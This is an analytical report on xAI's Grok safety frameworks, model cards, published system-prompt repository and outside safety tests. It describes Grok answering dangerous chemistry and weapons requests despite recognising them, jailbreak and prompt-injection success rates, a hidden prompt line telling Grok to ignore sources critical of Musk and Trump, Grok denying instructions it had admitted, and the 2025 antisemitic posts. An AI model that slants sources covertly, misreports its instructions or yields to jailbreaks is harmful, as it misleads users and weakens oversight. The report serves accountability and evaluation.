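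The first usable figures came with Grok 4.1, whose filter missed 3 percent of direct requests for restricted biology and 20 percent of those with an added prompt injection. The first figure is within the RMF's limit and the second is far above it, but the RMF doesn't specify which one counts. For Grok 4.20, xAI reported only that its filter refused "almost all direct requests" of this kind. The miss rate may well be under the limit, but the card doesn't give a number for it or any results for attacks on the filter.

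### Grok 4.6 and the missing virology threshold

In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI states that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". It treats the Virology Capabilities Test as one of the evaluations for these thresholds and reports a score of 67.4 percent with the safeguards off. The card doesn't give the threshold but refers readers to the FAIF, which it says "defines the capability thresholds". Its reference list links to the 30 June 2026 version of the FAIF.

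That version doesn't mention the virology test, and the December version describes it but sets no limit on the score. The only limit on a virology score in any of xAI's frameworks is the 15 percent in the February 2025 drafts, and Grok 4.6 scored more than four times that. That score doesn't prove the card's claim false, because the 15 percent was only an example, probably meant for a model with safeguards on, and xAI dropped it a year before the card came out.

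xAI may have an internal threshold that Grok 4.6 really is below. If it applies directly to this test, it must be higher than 67.4 percent, about three times the score of human specialists. xAI would then need to explain why a model so far above the specialists still offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", as it claims in the card. There are possible explanations. For instance, written troubleshooting may help less than hands-on experience, or the threshold may combine several tests. But a reader can't confirm the claim from the card, even with the framework open beside it.

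OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows nearly the same outline as xAI's June text, but it has a separate section on risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. xAI mentions such tiers only in passing. A table of xAI's tiers would have let readers check the Grok 4.6 claim.

The claim also changes xAI's argument for safety. For Grok 4, xAI accepted that the model had expert-level biological knowledge and relied on safeguards to keep the risk low. For Grok 4.6, it argues in part that the model's knowledge is below a dangerous level, although the newer model scores higher on the WMDP biology questions (90 percent, up from 87). xAI still uses filters and refusals for biology, so the change may make little practical difference. But if the model's lack of dangerous knowledge is part of the case for releasing it, readers need to know what level of knowledge xAI considers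 dangerous.

xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 for restricted queries might have been more useful here. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in two internal sets, which would easily meet that limit. It failed to refuse 9.3 percent of the hardest BioUseBench questions, but xAI ran that test without its production safeguards, so we can't tell from the result whether the deployed model would meet the limit. It is also unclear from the card whether xAI would count those questions as restricted.

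### What the critics say is missing

Stein-Perlman's criticism of the RMF goes beyond the choice of MASK. For biology and chemistry, he accepts that a company doesn't need a capability threshold if it already assumes that the model is dangerous and relies on safeguards. The risk then depends on how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker. A low answer rate on a fixed list of questions doesn't measure this, because an attacker who finds one reliable jailbreak can keep using it. He wanted xAI to have people try to break the safeguards, publish the results, and plan how it would detect and stop new attacks. xAI's later cards include more jailbreak tests, which meets part of this criticism.

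The RMF sets no numerical limit for hacking, and xAI again relied on unnamed outside assessors, as it had in the Grok 4 card. According to Stein-Perlman, the first version of the Grok 4 card named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, and left the card's date at 20 August. There may be a harmless reason, such as an agreement about publicity, but without the name, readers of the card don't know whom to ask whether the testers agreed with xAI's conclusion.

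He also doubted xAI's claim in the RMF that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. On the day the framework appeared, the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code base. The published conversations are weak evidence about how well xAI protects its model weights, but the alleged theft is more relevant, because an outside group could bribe or threaten an insider. In the June 2026 framework, xAI names insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats it plans for and cites an outside security standard, but it still publishes no test of its defences.

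Stein-Perlman later reposted the essay and wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not replied. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, similarly criticized the link between tests and decisions. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but found that the company did not specify which safeguards a breach would trigger. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the thresholds "effectively non-binding", partly because xAI had not defined who had authority to decide.

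The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its verdict does not cover the current framework. xAI has since answered part of the criticism by making an acceptable level of risk a condition of release. But the framework still doesn't name the person or body that makes this decision, or give outsiders any power to challenge it.

### The case for numerical limits

The best defence of the RMF is that it set numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. With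 a threshold that vague, a company can release almost any model and outsiders can't show that it broke its own rule.

By contrast, anyone could compare Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9 percent with the limit of 50, and Stein-Perlman did so within about two weeks. xAI deserves some credit for publishing both numbers. It chose the limit badly and did not enforce it, but the public knows this only because xAI had committed to a figure.

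This defence no longer works for xAI's current framework, which depends on whether the company finds a risk "acceptable". Giving up fixed numbers can be reasonable, because benchmarks become outdated quickly and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. Stein-Perlman himself thinks that no benchmark available in 2025 could give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment. An expert judgement based on all the evidence could be better than a bad number, but outsiders can assess it only if the company publishes its reasoning.

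Stelling and colleagues describe a way to combine the two. A company names a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once a model shows that sign. If the safeguards can't meet the standard, the company pauses development or deployment. For xAI, this could mean that any model above a certain virology score needs a filter that stops at least 19 in 20 restricted requests, including those that use jailbreaks. xAI has already published candidates for both numbers, a virology score in the February 2025 drafts and an answer rate in the RMF, but has never joined them in one rule.

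## The public repository of Grok's system prompts

The Grok 4 card links to xAI's GitHub repository xai-org/grok-prompts. xAI opened the repository in May 2025 as part of an apology. Twice in three months, Grok had behaved oddly on X because of a prompt change that xAI said it had not authorised.

### The February 2025 edit about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, users on X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that it told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could find the line because xAI let them see the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon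 as people pointed it out.

Babuschkin took the episode as proof that "the system is working as it should". Openness had exposed the edit, but xAI's own checks had not stopped it, and the line stayed in the prompt until people outside the company complained.

The edit showed how much one sentence in a prompt can change a model's answers. It told Grok to leave out certain evidence rather than to praise Musk, so a user would have seen an ordinary answer with sources and had no reason to suspect that some were missing. The change required no retraining and affected everyone who asked.

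Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was steering Grok by other means, such as further training. Routine model updates or different search results could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more transparency about controls other than the prompt.

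### "White genocide" and xAI's three promises

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. CNBC Africa carried a report that journalists had reproduced the behaviour from several accounts. Grok told some users that it had instructions to discuss the subject, but by the next morning it was denying this.

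xAI explained itself that Thursday, 15 May. In the statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes at length, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording.

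The only known version of the wording comes from Grok and appears in *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI. According to Grok, the prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain the strange replies well, but language models often invent such details. The essay adds that the instruction might have reached Grok through a separate tool instead of the prompt, though xAI attributed the replies to the prompt. Many people doubted that an employee had acted alone because Musk, who was born in South Africa, had repeatedly promoted the same narrative, but no public evidence settles the question.

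xAI promised three measures, which IT-Online lists in full:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review them and comment on "every prompt change".
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, since someone had got around the existing review process.
- It would set up a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

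Outsiders can check only the first measure, the public repository. It is also a poor remedy for the cause xAI gave, because an employee who secretly changes the live prompt has no reason to copy the change there. Better internal review would stop that employee, and a monitoring team would limit the damage.

Publishing the system prompts is a better safeguard against xAI itself. If the company wanted to bias Grok through the prompt, it would have to either publish the biasing instruction or publish a false prompt. The AI Futures Project argues that most companies avoid outright lies because regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly than silence. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, since an employee may be the only person able to expose a false prompt.

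The paper concedes that published prompts cannot reveal bias that a company trains into a model. Training takes weeks or months and suits a careful plan better than a sudden whim, so the paper also calls for companies to publish the document that sets out the values they train for. A prompt alone may not explain the softened answers about Musk and Trump.

### What the repository contains

xAI organises the repository by product. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a Chinese repost of the first files, lists prompts for four: the Grok 3 chatbot, the research feature DeepSearch, "Grok Explain" on X, and the bot that answers people who mention @grok there. The file for the chatbot is called grok3_official0330_p1.j2. If "0330" is a date, the text was already about six weeks old when xAI published it.

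By November 2025, xAI had added to the repository the prompts for Grok 4 on its website and on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It had also added the text that it puts before API customers' own prompts, as it does on Grok Code Fast 1. The repository therefore covered more than the "consumer products" that xAI mentions in the Grok 4 card.

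The repository also had gaps. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters, including a romantic companion called Ani, a therapist, and a conspiracy theorist whose prompt told it to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. None of these prompts is on the institute's November list. The characters are consumer products, and users have more reason to read an artificial therapist's instructions than those of a search tool.

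xAI publishes the prompts under the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse them. Anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers it as an online service, must release that version on the same terms. A researcher can therefore give Grok's published prompt to another company's model and see how much of Grok's behaviour comes from the prompt.

The files are Jinja templates, which mix fixed text with conditions and blanks. xAI's software turns them into a finished prompt at the start of a conversation. For example, it includes the lines about memory only if the user has memory switched on. Readers of the repository can see every optional passage but not which ones a particular user gets. The public files also can't contain the details that fill the blanks for each user. In December 2024, Willison relayed a security researcher's finding that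 Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location.

### Reading a published prompt

The Grok 3 chatbot's prompt is short, and its parts are easy to tell apart. It opens with the model's identity, "You are Grok 3 built by xAI", because a model can't be relied on to give its own name correctly from training alone.

The prompt then lists Grok's tools, which can analyse profiles, posts and links on X, and files that users upload. The tools are separate software, and these lines let Grok know that it can use them. The line about searching the web and X disappears when xAI's software sets a switch called "disable_search". Another switch, "enable_memory", adds that Grok can see details of earlier conversations. If a user asks Grok to forget something, Grok has to explain how the user can delete the memory, presumably because the model can't do so itself.

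Instructions on sourcing and tone govern how Grok uses what it finds, and the clearest examples are in later prompts. In July 2025 Willison quoted lines that instructed Grok to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics. Grok also had to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and did not need to tell the user so. The first instruction is sound research advice. The second is closer to the February edit because it makes Grok discount a whole class of sources without having to tell the user, but this time anyone could read the instruction in the repository.

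The tone instruction that Willison quoted told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Its effect depends heavily on how the model interprets that condition, especially right after a line describing the media as biased. Willison at first suspected that these lines had caused Grok's antisemitic posts that month, but xAI later blamed other lines.

The fourth kind is safety rules. In Grok 4's prompt, these include the refusal policy, jailbreak warning and honesty instruction that xAI credits with improving the model card's scores, so they are the most important part for readers of the model cards.

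### What a change history adds

GitHub keeps the old versions of Grok's system prompts. It stores each update as a "commit", a dated record of the lines added and removed, so readers can see when an instruction first appeared and compare Grok's behaviour before and after.

Willison found two commits from July 2025 that changed Grok's instructions. In one, xAI responded to Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions by adding a rule that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In the other, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about itself and to avoid searching for them, because when users asked for its surname, it had searched the web and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later added "even when asked", probably because users could still trigger the search by requesting it.

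The commit history shows that the rule against following Musk's opinions was added after launch. Someone who saw only the final text might instead conclude that Grok had been breaking the rule. A researcher with saved answers from before and after the commit can also test whether the rule worked.

A commit's date shows when xAI published a change, which may not be the day Grok started using it. Willison described xAI's updates as manual and urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

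The commit history also starts after the February line and the May instruction, the two edits that led to the repository, so outsiders still can't check xAI's account of either. A commenter in isaacfrond's *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, a Hacker News thread, pointed out that xAI had uploaded everything in a single commit. xAI could have included the earlier versions, since it must have had them to undo the changes.

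### No updates after November 2025

xAI's account page on GitHub shows that, as of September 2026, the company had last updated the repository on 18 November 2025. That was the day after it released Grok 4.1. It had since released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6 without changing a file. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, and there is no sign of a published prompt for it either.

Updates had been patchy before that. In late October 2025, the repository's latest change was from 2 September, more than two weeks before the release of Grok 4 Fast. That model may have used Grok 4's prompt unchanged. It is harder to believe that the prompt stayed the same through four releases over most of a year, one of which, Grok 4.20, introduced a team of agents.

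| Product or model | Published prompt |
|---|---|
| Grok 3 chatbot, DeepSearch, Grok Explain, @grok bot on X | In the repository since May 2025 |
| Grok 4 chatbot | In the repository by July 2025 |
| Models served through the API | xAI's prefix only, by November 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | No update at its release |
| Grok 4.1 | Repository updated the day after its release |
| Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6 | No update since their release, as of September 2026 |
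| Grok 4.7 | None found |
| Companions and other personas | Not on the November 2025 list |
| Grok Build, the coding agent | In a separate repository since July 2026 |

xAI has not said that it stopped. On its account page it still describes the files as "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X", with no note that they are old, and it has not marked the repository as archived. But it left the link out of the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards. A visitor could easily take the files for Grok's current instructions. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an automatic summary from around May 2026, calls the repository "actively updated" and, further down the same page, dates the last commit to six months earlier.

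People who follow the publication of system prompts seem to have stopped counting xAI's repository. In April 2026 Willison, who had examined xAI's commits closely the year before, wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

Users are still sending the feedback that xAI invited. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the number of open issues (comments or complaints from users) rose from 46 to 66, and 27 proposed changes were waiting for an answer. xAI may read this feedback, but it has not changed the files in response.

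xAI still maintains other code on GitHub, and updated its repositories for X's recommendation algorithm and for Grok Build, its coding agent, on 10 September 2026. Grok Build's code includes the agent's system prompts, so programmers can read more recent instructions than users of the chatbot can. This release, too, followed a scandal. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 users discovered the tool was uploading whole folders of their files to xAI's storage, in one case including passwords and private photos. xAI disabled the uploads and published the code within about a day.

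According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the main prompt in Grok Build's code has no secrecy rule, but the prompts for its sub-agents, which handle parts of a job, tell them not to reveal their instructions. In a 2025 post that he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. The secrecy rule has little effect while the code is public, but it would matter if xAI used the same prompts in a closed-source product.

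## Checking the published prompts against what Grok runs

xAI updates its prompt repository by hand. A file there is the company's statement of what it tells Grok, and nothing in the file proves that Grok's servers use the same text. Even an accurate file covers only part of what shapes an answer. The rest includes the model's training, its search results, its filters and any text that other software adds to the prompt before the model reads it. In July 2025 Grok misbehaved in two different ways within a few days. If xAI's explanations are right, the cause was missing from the published prompts both times.

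### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Techyes reported that over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompts telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By 8 July, Fortune (2025) was quoting the new wording, which one of its interviewees called more aggressive than earlier versions.

On 8 July Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI removed the line from the repository. Anyone following the files would have taken the removal as an admission that the line had caused the posts.

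xAI's account changed several times that week. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a first statement, in which xAI promised to block hate speech before Grok posts it and mentioned updating the model. The next day, according to PolitiFact, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's later, longer explanation that a change to the software that feeds the X bot had brought back old code, which added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt for 16 hours.

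| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | Event | Visible in the repository at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Code change brings in the outdated instructions | No |
| 8 July | Antisemitic posts; xAI turns the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. | No |
| 8 July, evening | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 12 July | xAI's explanation, with the text of the outdated instructions, is public | No |
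| 15 July | xAI restores the line | Yes |

xAI said it ran experiments on the eleven outdated instructions to find which had caused the hateful replies. It blamed three, which Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to repeat the hatred in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

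These instructions were not public when Grok was following them. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the sentence about offending people in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. But another of the eleven instructions called Grok "extremely skeptical", and the prompts that xAI published in May used the same phrase, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The outdated set may therefore have been an earlier version of the May prompt, one that xAI retired before it opened the repository. That would be an innocent explanation for the missing sentence, but the history starts too late to confirm it.

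The repository did not help people find the cause of the posts, and for a few days it misled them. A provocative line appeared in it just before the posts and disappeared just after, but the instructions that xAI later blamed were elsewhere.

The published line may still have contributed, but several facts suggest it wasn't the main cause. It had been in the prompt for a day or two before the code change. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found the same line in the prompt of Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after the posts, so xAI had removed the line from one product while releasing another that contained it. It then restored the line. xAI is unlikely to have done either if it thought the line had produced "MechaHitler". But the rest of the explanation depends on xAI's own account, because the company published neither the results of its experiments nor any record of the code change.

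*Grok 4* (Willison, 2025) quotes a different objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who called it "very credulous" to attribute the posts to a prompt update. He argued that a small prompt change can't push other models into racism and Nazism, and that if one was enough to do this to Grok, xAI must take a looser approach to safety than its competitors.

The first part of that is too strong. Bicking cites no tests, and in the 2024 AgentHarm study a simple jailbreak template got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with most of the malicious tasks. But a jailbreak is an attack, and the blamed lines were only clumsy style advice. A well-trained model told to match the tone of a conversation should still not praise Hitler. xAI stressed that the code change was independent of the underlying language model. That explains how the lines got into the prompt, but not why the model followed them so far. Musk's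 remark about compliance fits Bicking's view better than it fits the later explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since a software fault could have supplied the instructions and weak training could have let them work, but a prompt repository could only ever reveal the first of these problems.

### Re-running old prompts

Dated prompts make it possible to compare Grok's answers under different versions, and the *New York Times* did so. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used the API to give Grok the prompts xAI had used at different times, and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say without neutral statistics. With the prompt of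 6 July, it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents.

By 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Its answers on social questions such as abortion still leaned left. A version that xAI sells to businesses, without its editorial instructions, was much more neutral.

This is better evidence than comparing dates, because the reporters changed the prompt and saw the answers change. Without the repository, outsiders would have had a much harder time showing that xAI's edits had a political effect.

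However, this method recreates only the Grok that the published files describe. A reporter who loaded the prompt of 6 July would not have had the eleven instructions that the bot on X received late the next day, or the threads it was replying to. *The Decoder* still links the Hitler posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect and does not mention the eleven later ones.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's views

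The second episode began with the release of Grok 4. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, the model searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject. It wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's view "could provide context, given his influence", then answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* includes a more explicit line from another user's trace, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

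The behaviour was erratic. When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, he got a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model also looked up Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

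No known part of Grok's prompt instructs it to search Musk's posts. Willison had the model repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The closest instruction was to find sources representing all parties to a controversy, which searching one person's posts does not do. Willison guessed that Grok turns to Musk when asked for its opinion because it can identify itself as Grok, built by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner.

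xAI's response supports him. In a comment in the prompt itself, which *The Decoder* reproduced on 13 July, the company wrote that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own model, especially one that makes a "truth-seeking" chatbot look like its owner's mouthpiece, when it could have blamed a line of text.

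The only relevant part of the prompt was the harmless sentence that tells the model it is Grok 4 and that xAI built it. The model's response to that sentence came from its training, so someone could have read the whole prompt before launch and not predicted the searches. This doesn't mean that xAI trained Grok to obey Musk, and Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended.

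The rule about independent analysis, which xAI added to the prompt on 15 July, doesn't remove Grok's learned tendency to search for Musk's views. It works only where that prompt is in use, so Grok might still search for them in a product with different instructions. The August model card includes no test for this behaviour, and outsiders can't tell from the published files whether xAI ever fixed the model itself.

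### Instructions outside the published files

xAI's promise to publish prompts for its consumer products left out the API. In the Grok 4 Fast card of September 2025, xAI describes a fixed safety prompt there, like the one on Grok Code Fast 1, but does not print the text. A business customer can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but cannot override the policy.

The prefix was in the repository by November, when the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the repository's contents. The repository did not change between 2 September and late October, so either the prefix was already there when the card appeared and xAI failed to mention it, or xAI added it at least a month later. The difference matters to a customer whose application refuses a request, because their own prompt may not explain the refusal.

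The companions, which are missing from the institute's list, are a clearer omission. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) described relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing for a character, and warned that they encourage dependency. Software may handle the levels, but the character presumably has instructions for how to behave at each one. Readers of the repository can't find out whether a companion is instructed to discourage a user from leaving, or what it should do if the user seems to be a child.

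The list has no file for an image product either. According to the Grok 4.20 card, the model can generate images on the web and on X through a separate tool, Grok Imagine. The copy of Grok 4's prompt that Willison saved as simonw (2025) requires the chatbot to ask for confirmation if the user seems to want a picture. That instruction applies before the image tool runs and doesn't show what the tool will draw. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images of women and children that Grok had produced. The public could not read any written instructions the image tool had at that point.

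### How to check a published prompt

The first check is whether a commit appeared shortly before the day Grok's behaviour changed. A match suggests that the prompt change was the cause but doesn't prove it, as the July posts show. The *Times* method can test this by running the old and new prompts on the same questions. A mismatch is more informative. If behaviour changes and the file doesn't, xAI has changed something else or has not updated the file. The repository's last commit was on 18 November 2025, so this applies to every later change in Grok's behaviour.

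A reader can next compare the prompt with the model card's description of it. xAI contradicts itself in the Grok 4 Fast card. In describing the lying test, it writes that telling the model to be honest reduces deception and that it has implemented this in Grok 4 Fast. In the results, it writes that the deployed prompt has no explicit instruction against deceptive behaviour. The instruction cut the dishonesty rate by more than half when reasoning was on, so the deployed model's rate depends heavily on which statement is true. A reader can look for the instruction in the published file, but only a file that xAI dated and labelled for Grok 4 Fast would show which is true, and the repository had no update at that model's release.

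This check is impossible for Grok 4.20. Its model card doesn't link to the repository, whose contents were almost five months old by then. Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely than earlier models did, so the prompt's text mattered more just as readers lost access to a current version.

The final step is to list the products that use Grok and look for a published prompt file for each one. The chatbot, the bot on X, the API, the companions, the voice mode and the image tool can all have different instructions. If a product has no file, a claim about "Grok's system prompt" may be true of the chatbot but not of that product, though the missing file doesn't show that the product's instructions are bad.

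### Asking the model for its prompt

Outsiders also compare the published files with the text that Grok gives when someone asks for its instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a Hacker News thread, Willison argued that this text is normally accurate. He wrote that people using different methods recover the same text, that language models are very good at repeating what they have just read, and that he had never seen an invented prompt that fooled people. Another commenter replied that a prompt could contain a decoy and an instruction to show only the decoy. Willison thought that someone would eventually expose such a trick.

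He is probably right that the repeated text is usually close to the real prompt. But it is still weak proof, even when it isn't a decoy, because the copy may be incomplete. A reader of the copy Willison saved pointed out that it lacked the descriptions of Grok's tools. Each copy also comes from one conversation, so it can't show what other users get or what the model received a day earlier.

Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, first appeared to refuse to show its prompt. Willison then learned that the website might have failed to display the text, and later that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. If so, even an exact match with the published file would not prove that the model runs on that prompt, because it could have copied the text from the web.

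Anonymous copies are even weaker evidence. A page by the GitHub user pre63 (2025), online in December 2025, shows a long safety text before the Grok 4 prompt. Its list of forbidden activities matches the Grok 4 Fast card item by item, but the card had been public for months, so a forger could have copied the list. The match also doesn't support the parts of the page that would be new information, such as a line allowing dark and violent themes in fictional adult content. A better check is to compare the page with the API prefix in xAI's own repository.

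### What would verify a prompt

Willison's proposal to update the repository automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt would end the long periods when the published files don't match the prompts in use. It might not have revealed the July instructions, because they came from old code elsewhere in the system, and a program that copied the official prompt file would have left them out.

A useful record therefore has to cover the finished prompt, after all of xAI's software has added its parts. For each version, xAI could compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It could sign the hash and record it, with the time, product and model checkpoint, in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The hash would have to exclude details about individual users, or it would differ for every conversation. If xAI later published a prompt,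 anyone could compute its hash and check it against the log. The company could even keep a prompt private for a while and still prove its wording later.

A signed log can't stop a company from logging one text and running another. To detect this, an independent auditor needs access to the servers. The auditor could draw a random sample of live requests, remove the users' messages and compare everything else with the logged versions. On 8 July 2025 such a check would have found eleven extra lines in the prompt of the bot on X. The check would be useful only if the sample included the API, the companions and the image tool, and if xAI didn't know in advance which requests the auditor would pick.

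## Outside tests of what the cards claim

xAI wrote or chose the requests, attacks and grader for most of the safety results in its cards. Outsiders have run their own tests on at least five Grok models since July 2025. Some of their results look far worse than xAI's and a few look better, but the two can rarely be compared directly because the outsiders used different requests, safeguards or model versions.

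### Grok 4 at launch and on Microsoft's cloud

*xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), the LessWrong post that Al-Sibai cited in July, reports tests of the chatbot on 10 and 11 July, the two days after the launch. Grok answered requests on topics including chemical weapons, illegal drugs, terrorist propaganda and suicide. The anonymous author used no elaborate jailbreak and at most claimed an educational purpose. In several cases the model's visible reasoning described the request as dangerous or illegal, but the model still answered it.

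Six weeks later xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 1 percent or less of harmful requests. Both findings can be true, because xAI may have changed the safeguards in between. In a 15 July update to the post, the author reported that simple keyword filters now blocked some questions about chemistry, biology and self-harm, but did not stop the post's methods. The author spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further change. xAI then had five more weeks to change the safeguards before it published the card.

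The requests in the post also differed from xAI's. xAI tested requests with a plainly criminal purpose, and a model could refuse all of those but still answer someone who claims to be studying. The post gives examples rather than a rate, so it is good evidence that the safeguards at launch failed on easy requests, but it doesn't show how often.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether this mattered. One argued that refusals have almost nothing to do with existential risk, which depends on how capable a model is, and that ignoring "safety theater" is not negligence. A later commenter replied that xAI's safety case for Grok 4 in biology and chemistry depends on safeguards, not on a lack of ability, so if the safeguards don't work, xAI has failed at something basic it set out to do. The reply is the better argument for judging the card because it holds xAI to its own reasoning.

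Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 on its Azure cloud, ran its own evaluation. On a catalogue page last updated in September 2025, it warned customers that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way. It found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft advised customers to write safety instructions into the system prompt, use its content filter, and run their own tests before putting the model into a product.

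The warning omits the scores, the test dates and the names of the other models, so it supports little more than a ranking. Microsoft sells the filter it recommends, but it also sells Grok 4 and has little reason to disparage it, which makes the warning more credible than a rival's would be. The warning is also compatible with the card. xAI credits its system prompt with much of Grok 4's good behaviour, so Microsoft should have found worse behaviour if it tested the model without that prompt.

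### Standard tests and jailbreaks on later models

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in January 2026. Five were language models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which is from the same family as the Grok 4.1 that xAI had described in its November card.

Grok came last overall on the standard tests. On average across five sets of questions, 66.6 percent of its answers were safe, compared with 91.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap between the two was widest on StrongREJECT, where Grok scored 58.3 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 96.7. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, Grok scored 60.7 percent and the other four models scored between 88 and 92. Grok was not last on a test of social bias, where it scored 70 percent and Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 45.

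The researchers then tried 30 jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests. Grok gave safe responses 46.4 percent of the time, second of the five models behind GPT-5.2 at 54.3 percent. This contradicts the researchers' summary, which ranks Grok "last or near-last across all dimensions", so the detailed results are a safer guide. The researchers also give Grok exactly 45.97 percent for both multilingual safety and compliance with regulations, which may be a copying error.

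In its card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported that the model answered 5 to 7 percent of harmful requests, and at most 2 percent when xAI added a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are meant to raise that rate, so if it falls, the attacks were probably weak or so familiar that the model detected them. Ma and colleagues found that attacks built on fixed templates now mostly fail, while those that adapt over several turns still work. Different models, requests and graders explain some of the gap between xAI's 2 percent and the 54 percent of unsafe responses in the outside test, but the choice of attacks probably explains much of it.

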